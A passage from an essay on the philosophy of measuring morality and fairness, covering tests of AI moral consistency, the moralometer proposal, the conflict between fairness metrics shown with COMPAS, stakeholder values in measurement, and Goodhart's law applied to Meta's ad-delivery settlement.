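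Consistency over time is also a doubtful measure because people can change their minds for good reasons. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls described a method called reflective equilibrium, in which people compare their judgements about cases with their general principles and revise either until they fit. The nurse might at first think that harmless errors needn't be reported, then change her mind after accepting that patients have a right to know about their treatment. A tester who compared her earlier and later answers would record an inconsistency, although her reasoning had improved.

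Lazar agrees that coherence doesn't mean sticking to past judgements. He takes it to mean gradually adjusting judgements to fit one another, and treating a contradiction as a reason to look for a resolution. He answers the objection that people are rarely coherent by saying that institutions and other people's criticism help keep lapses in check, and that human limits needn't set the standard for AI.

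The tests described here measure something narrower than this adjustment, because they present each choice to a model separately and it is never shown that two of its answers conflict. A closer test of reflective equilibrium would show the model both answers, ask it to resolve the conflict, and check whether it applies the resolution to new cases. Passing this test would be better evidence of reasoning than a low rate of cycles, because the model would have to work out what its earlier judgements implied.

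Even so, a model could resolve a conflict the wrong way. If it holds that nurses shouldn't humiliate colleagues but approves of one humiliating reprimand, it can restore coherence by giving up either view. Rawls gave more weight to considered judgements, which people make calmly and without a personal stake in the outcome. A tester can check whether a person was calm and impartial, but the equivalent check for a language model is unclear.

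## Does the measurer's own moral stance undermine the measurement?

Even a test of consistency depends on somebody's moral views. A researcher who counts a chatbot as inconsistent when a sad story changes its advice to a nurse has already decided that the story is morally irrelevant. A hospital that grades its nurses' honesty also has to decide whether a white lie to a frightened patient counts against them, and how serious it is compared with hiding an error.

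These decisions determine what the grade describes. Bias in the grading is a different problem, as when an examiner marks a nurse down because he dislikes her. The hospital can reduce the effect of one examiner's dislike by adding more examiners, but if they all follow the same rule about white lies, every grade will still depend on that rule.

### Could an instrument measure how good a person is?

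In *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness* (2025), psychologist Jessie Sun and philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel ask what it would take to build a "moralometer", an instrument that compares people by how moral they are overall. They describe the paper as a partly adversarial collaboration, and Sun remains more optimistic than Schwitzgebel about measuring broad moral traits.

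A moralometer could use flexible or fixed criteria. With flexible criteria, a judge rates how moral someone is, say from 0 to 100, by whatever standard the judge holds. With fixed criteria, researchers choose the standard in advance, for example by giving equal weight to compassion, honesty, fairness and loyalty. Both methods therefore depend on someone's moral choices, the judge's in the first case and the researchers' in the second.

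Sun and Schwitzgebel set four conceptual requirements:

- There are general facts about how good people are.
- The instrument correctly identifies which characteristics are good and which are bad.
- It weighs those characteristics correctly against each other.
- It applies clearly and consistently across people, groups and times.

They assume the most extreme forms of moral relativism are false, but think even moderate forms are a problem for the requirement of general facts. Giving $10 to charity may mean something different morally for a rich person than for a poor one, so giving both the same credit on a fixed scale could be inaccurate.

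People agree surprisingly well about which traits matter morally. When students at two American universities rated the moral relevance of various traits, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.98. But agreement doesn't guarantee correctness, and someone with terrible values can give sincere ratings. Adolf Eichmann, who helped organise the Holocaust, apparently thought highly of his fellow Nazis' characters.

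Weighing moral traits against each other is even harder. Sun and Schwitzgebel ask who is more moral, someone stingy but fair or someone generous who plays favourites. They suspect that such questions often have no exact answer, though rough comparisons remain possible. For example, Stalin was clearly a worse person than Martin Luther King, whatever virtues Stalin had.

Flexible criteria make ratings less consistent because judges may value different traits. Suppose Abigail is more compassionate and fair than Chien-Ho but less respectful of authority and less pure. A judge who cares only about compassion and fairness will rate Abigail higher, but a judge who cares about all four traits may not. Fixed criteria avoid this problem, but they can differ from what people understand by morality. A strictly utilitarian scale might give a parent more credit for donating $20,000 to the global poor than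 for spending it on a child's education. Such a scale could be philosophically defensible and still be a poor guide to whom people admire or blame.

### Asking, watching and scanning

Even with the right criteria, someone has to collect the evidence. Sun and Schwitzgebel consider four sources: self-reports, reports by people who know the person being assessed, observed behaviour, and biological signs.

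People know more than anyone else about their own motives and secret acts, but they may flatter themselves. If everyone exaggerated equally, self-ratings would still rank people correctly, but a study of prisoners suggests that people don't. The prisoners rated themselves above the average member of the community on every prosocial trait in the study except obeying the law. Better people may also be more willing to notice their own faults, so they could score lower than worse people.

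High stakes make self-reports less trustworthy. Jeromy Anglim and colleagues found in 2017 that job applicants scored 0.50 standard deviations higher on sincerity, and 0.86 higher on fairness, than people who took the same questionnaire for research. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average applicant scored higher on fairness than about 81% of the research participants.

Friends and colleagues have less reason to defend a person's self-image than she does, but they see only part of her life and tend to describe her even more favourably than she describes herself. The ideal informant knows her well and doesn't particularly like her, but such people are rare and she is unlikely to nominate one. Combining reports from a friend, a partner and a colleague would help, although researchers may struggle to recruit all three.

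It is often unclear what a single act reveals about someone's morality, even though behaviour looks like a more objective measure. In one study, 47% of online workers gave financial need as their main reason for keeping a bonus instead of donating it, so a researcher who recorded them as selfish would have misread many. The most revealing acts, such as risking one's life for a stranger, are too rare to distinguish most people from one another. Sun and Schwitzgebel judge all existing biological measures, including genes, brain scans and hormones, too indirect or too noisy to support conclusions about anyone's general morality.

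They expect any feasible moralometer to have a small to medium correlation with actual goodness at best. If both scores and goodness follow bell curves, a test with a correlation of 0.3, which psychologists often call medium, would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 60% of the time (½ + arcsin(0.3)/π). Such a test might be useful for comparing the averages of large groups, provided the errors affect both groups alike, but it would be a poor basis for choosing which of two nurses to promote.

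The authors think narrower measurements are more promising. Researchers could study one trait, such as honesty, or one behaviour, such as giving to charity. They could measure how well people meet a stated standard without claiming that the standard is correct, or study moral reputation without claiming that it is deserved. *The Conceptual and Methodological Challenges of Developing a Moralometer* (Schwitzgebel, 2025), a summary of the project, adds that conclusions about group differences may be warranted if enough independent evidence agrees. The paper classes Kohlberg's interview and the Defining Issues Test as measures of psychological components that don't necessarily reflect how moral a person is.

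Labelling a score narrowly solves much of the problem, because "She scores high on a scale that weighs four virtues equally" can be true even if the virtues deserve unequal weights. The measurer still has to make some moral choices, since a scale for honesty needs a rule about white lies. A hospital manager who reads the results may also forget the narrow label and remember only that one nurse is "more moral" than another.

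### Fair by two measures and unfair by a third

With fairness, the moral choice can be mathematically unavoidable. Suppose a court uses a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend. The share of defendants who go on to reoffend, called the base rate, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

The program's precision is the share of flagged people who reoffend. Its true-positive rate is the share of reoffenders it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders it flags. Suppose precision and the true-positive rate are both 80% in each group. For 1,000 defendants from each group, the results must be as follows.

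| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Rightly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| True-positive rate | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

Among people who will not reoffend, the program therefore flags those in group A four times as often as those in group B. The program is fair if fairness means equal precision or equal true-positive rates, but unfair if it means equal false-positive rates.

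The programmers can't remove this conflict with better code alone. Let *b* be the base rate, *t* the true-positive rate and *p* the precision. The program rightly flags a share *tb* of the group, and for each right flag there are (1 − *p*)/*p* wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of people who don't reoffend, 1 − *b*, gives

false-positive rate = *t* × *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*)/*p*.

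For group A this is 0.8 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.20, and for group B it is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.05. If the program correctly flags anyone, all three rates can match only if the base rates are equal or the program never flags anyone wrongly.

The court could insist on equal false-positive rates, but it would have to give up something else. If it accepted a rate of 20% in group B and still caught 80% of reoffenders there, the program would flag 160 people wrongly and 160 correctly, so precision would fall to 50%. If it instead cut the rate in group A to 5% and kept precision at 80%, the program would flag 25 people wrongly and 100 correctly, and miss 400 of the 500 reoffenders.

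Each measure can be defended on moral grounds. Equal precision means a flag gives the judge equally strong evidence about members of either group. Equal true-positive rates mean the program flags the same share of reoffenders in each group, which matters to their potential victims. Equal false-positive rates protect people who will not reoffend from a higher risk of being flagged because of their group.

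The false-positive rate also depends on who else is in the group. If police charged another 500 people from group A who would not reoffend, and the program flagged none of them, the rate would fall from 20% to 10%, even though the program would treat the original 1,000 defendants as before. This is a good reason not to treat the false-positive rate as the whole of fairness, but neither this point nor equal precision answers the complaint of someone the program wrongly flagged. The formula shows that the court has to choose, but making that choice requires a moral judgment.

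American courts use a program called COMPAS to assess defendants. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the program had labelled 44.9% of black defendants who didn't reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white ones. Northpointe, which made the program, replied that the scores predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups.

### Confusing fairness with its metric

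Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that computer scientists often fail to distinguish constructs such as fairness from the procedures used to measure them. They call fairness "essentially contested", meaning that people understand it in different and sometimes conflicting ways. People may agree on what fairness is but disagree about how to measure it, or they may disagree about what it is. The second kind of disagreement is about values, and Jacobs and Wallach want people to debate it openly, because mathematical language excludes many of the people a program affects.

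COMPAS counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Suppose that half of each group reoffends, but police arrest every reoffender in group A and only 40% of those in group B. The records would show base rates of 50% and 20%, and every rate in the table would describe arrests rather than crimes. People who disagree about fairness could still work together to find out whether this has happened, but they could not use that research to settle whether equal precision matters more than equal false-positive rates.

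A careless choice of procedure can also build in an injustice that nobody meant to endorse. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) describes a company that measures employees' quality by their past salaries. If the company has underpaid women, the measure will rate them as worse employees, and a manager who relies on it will have a seemingly objective reason to keep underpaying them.

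Researchers have put much more effort into measuring fairness than other ethical principles. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collects 791 measures of how well AI systems follow ethical principles, drawn from 257 articles. Fairness accounts for 46.4% of the measures, and fairness, transparency, privacy and trust together account for about 90%. The other seven principles, including dignity and responsibility, make up the rest. The review covers only literature found by February 2024.

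Most of the fairness measures (87.5%) assessed a model or its output. The court's program could do well on such a measure even if judges ignored its flags for one group and followed them for the other. Rismani and colleagues also found that many measures came with little guidance on thresholds. A false-positive gap of 15 percentage points doesn't determine whether the court should stop using the program. Someone who sets a limit of 5 or 20 points is deciding how much unequal treatment is acceptable.

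The review required some interpretation. Two researchers independently classified the first 100 measures by the hazards and harms they relate to and resolved their disagreements, but the lead author classified most of the rest. The authors acknowledge that this makes their categories partly subjective. This subjectivity probably has little effect on the finding that fairness dominates, which depends mostly on each article's own statement of which principle it measured.

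### Claims that mix fact and value

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls a hypothesis a mixed claim if it is about an empirical relation but at least one of its terms presupposes a value judgement. "Ethics training improves nurses' moral reasoning" is an example. Researchers can test it by comparing trained and untrained nurses, but they first need a view about which reasoning is better.

An older response is to make the value judgement conditional on a standard that the researcher need not endorse. Ernest Nagel, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, distinguished estimating how far something meets a standard from appraising, which means endorsing the standard. A researcher could report only that training raised nurses' scores on the Nursing Dilemma Test and let others decide whether higher scores are better. This resembles Sun and Schwitzgebel's recommendation to use narrow labels.

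Alexandrova wants to keep mixed claims because people study well-being to learn what makes lives go well, and a value-free substitute wouldn't answer that question. Nagel's distinction is still useful, because it lets two people with different values agree about a result. But it doesn't help a hospital that promotes the nurse with the higher score, because the hospital has endorsed the standard and owes her colleagues a reason for it.

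Alexandrova thinks that research on mixed claims can be objective if researchers make their value assumptions explicit and expose them to public scrutiny. As an example, she cites an online poll in which the UK's Office for National Statistics asked citizens what mattered to them before it chose its measures of well-being. By "objective" she means a property of the procedure, whereas metrologists mean that a result reflects only the quantity being measured.

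Rodriguez Duque, Tal and Barbic (2024), in *The role of ethical and social values in psychosocial measurement*, go further and argue that a psychological measurement needs ethical as well as epistemic justification, that is, moral reasons as well as evidence that it yields knowledge. They give four reasons:

- Researchers often measure people in order to improve their lives.
- Concepts such as depression have several meanings, and choosing one depends on values.
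- Being measured can itself help or harm a person.
- Theories of how people answer questionnaires are too loose to settle which measure is correct.

Physicists have defined temperature in more than one way, but hardly anyone's welfare depends on which definition they use. In contrast, people who design health questionnaires have to decide whose activities matter, because a broken finger may ruin a violinist's well-being and barely affect a philosopher's.

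The researchers worked with Foundry, a network of health centres for people aged 12 to 24 in British Columbia. Its clinicians used the PHQ-9, a nine-question test for depression. One question in the original version is about trouble concentrating on reading a newspaper, which few teenagers do. The test also focuses on problems, whereas Foundry's therapy is meant to build on a client's strengths. Some clinicians would have preferred to spend the time talking with their clients.

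The proposed remedy is "ethical iterations". The people running the test identify the values behind it, collect evidence about its effects, and ask those affected what matters to them. They then use what they have learned to revise the values and the test, and repeat the process. Foundry might reword a question, choose another test, or make sure that a clinician discusses the answers with each client.

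These are sensible ways to improve a test, but Rodriguez Duque and colleagues also make the stronger claim that when a test conflicts with the values of the people it affects, those people may doubt its authority and not just its usefulness. This is right if the conflict is about what "depression" should mean, because the test may then be measuring something else. It is less convincing when everyone agrees on the meaning. Suppose a hospital used an accurate test of honesty to find and dismiss potential whistle-blowers. This use would be wicked, but the scores would be no less accurate. Ethical reasons can justify measuring one property rather than another, but evidence is still needed to show that the test detects it.

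### Whose values should count?

If researchers have to rely on somebody's values, they could use those of the stakeholders, the people the measurement affects. Supporters of this proposal disagree about who those people are. Rodriguez Duque and colleagues mainly consult people who use or take the test. The philosopher Andrew Schroeder prefers the values of the democratic public, because people may lose trust in science if researchers adapt their measures to particular groups.

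Suppose the hospital wants to score how well nurses reason about errors. Patients may want the score to reward openness, nurses may want it to reward treating colleagues fairly, and managers may care most about avoiding lawsuits. Rodriguez Duque and colleagues assume for simplicity that such values can ultimately be reconciled, and they leave persistent conflicts to future work, though those are the conflicts on which a hospital would most need guidance. A vote could produce a legitimate compromise, but the majority might be wrong about what good reasoning is, just as it might be when an answer key is taken from a survey.

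*We Should Not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values* (Ohnesorge, 2024) raises a different objection, that the proposal assumes researchers could quantify a property in many ways, one for each group's values. Ohnesorge counts a property as quantified when researchers are justified in measuring it on at least an interval scale, where differences between scores are meaningful. He argues that finding even one way to do this can take physicists decades or centuries, and that nobody has shown that there are many.

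His example is the size of earthquakes. Early scales measured intensity, an earthquake's effects at a particular place. The Rossi–Forel scale had ten levels, with signs ranging from seismograph readings to "general panic". It served its stakeholders well, because residents' reports were used to make maps of dangerous areas. But nobody could show that the step from level 3 to level 5 was as large as the step from 6 to 8, and the different signs didn't always increase together.

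In 1935 Charles Richter introduced magnitude, which gives each earthquake a single number. He calculated it as

*M* = log₁₀(*A*/*A*₀),

where *A* is the largest movement on a seismograph and *A*₀ is the movement that a standard shock would cause at the same distance. An earthquake that moves the instrument 1,000 times as much as the standard shock has a magnitude of 3. A later scale measures what happens at the fault itself, and seismologists can check its values across regions and instruments.

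To do this, they had to redefine earthquake size and set aside what residents cared about. The new number was of little use for mapping local danger, and in this century researchers returned to residents' reports for that purpose. Ohnesorge concludes that if quantifying a property often means abandoning the concept stakeholders value, researchers who insist on alignment will often have to give up quantification. He agrees that measures need political legitimacy, but doesn't yet offer a source for it other than alignment.

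The argument is strong against anyone who expects consultation to produce a scale as good as a physicist's, but weaker against people who want only a defensible ranking. The intensity scale ranked earthquakes' effects usefully without being quantitative in Ohnesorge's sense, and Rodriguez Duque and colleagues themselves warn against reading a depression questionnaire like a ruler. Both earthquake scales survived, so stakeholders can still have a say in which one to use for a given purpose.

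The case also gives little support to leaving moral scales to experts. When seismologists ignored residents' concerns, they found a physical property they could check in several independent ways. Nobody has shown that researchers would find a comparable property in moral reasoning by ignoring nurses and patients.

### When the score becomes the goal

Stakeholders can dispute a moral score only if they know how it works, which is one reason Sun and Schwitzgebel recommend measures that people can understand. They admit that publishing the criteria can also teach people how to look good on the test, and they quote a version of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

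They also worry about what would happen if many employers used the same moralometer. At present, if one manager misjudges a nurse's character, the next may judge her more favourably. With a shared instrument, they could all make the same mistake about her.

A 2022 legal settlement turned a score for fairness into a target. Meta, which owns Facebook, settled a case with the US Department of Justice over discrimination in how it delivered housing advertisements, and agreed to reduce what the settlement calls variance. Suppose that, among people who fit an advertiser's criteria, men and women each receive half of all the advertisements Meta shows, but women receive 60% of the showings of one housing advertisement. The variance is half the sum of the two differences, ½(|0.5 − 0.6| + |0.5 − 0.4|) = 0.1, or 10%. Meta has to keep the variance by gender to 10% or less for 91.7% of advertisements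 with at least 1,000 showings.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, point out that a company could meet this target without giving anyone a better chance of finding a home. If Meta has shown an advertisement 600 times to women and 400 times to men, it could bring the variance to zero by showing the advertisement another 200 times to men who have already seen it. Or it could show the advertisement 200 fewer times to women, which would make some women worse off and no men better off.

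The target also counts every advertisement equally, however many people see it. Suppose 92 out of 100 advertisements are shown 1,000 times each and meet the limit, while the other eight are shown a million times each and don't. Meta would pass with 92%, although only about 1% of the showings came from advertisements that met the limit.

The settlement allows these things, but that doesn't prove Meta did them. To see what happened in practice, Imana and colleagues ran pairs of identical advertisements, one with Meta's new system and one without. The system reduced the variance but also raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The variance still accurately described how Meta divided the showings between groups, but it had become a worse guide to whether people could find out about housing, which was why the variance mattered.

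The researchers also tested a simple alternative that splits an advertiser's budget between groups. It reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and at a lower cost, so the loss came from how Meta pursued the target and was not an unavoidable result of fairness. Every four months, an outside reviewer checks Meta's compliance by recalculating the variance from data that Meta supplies. The reviewer receives no cost data, so the calculation would not show a rise in the cost of reaching each person.
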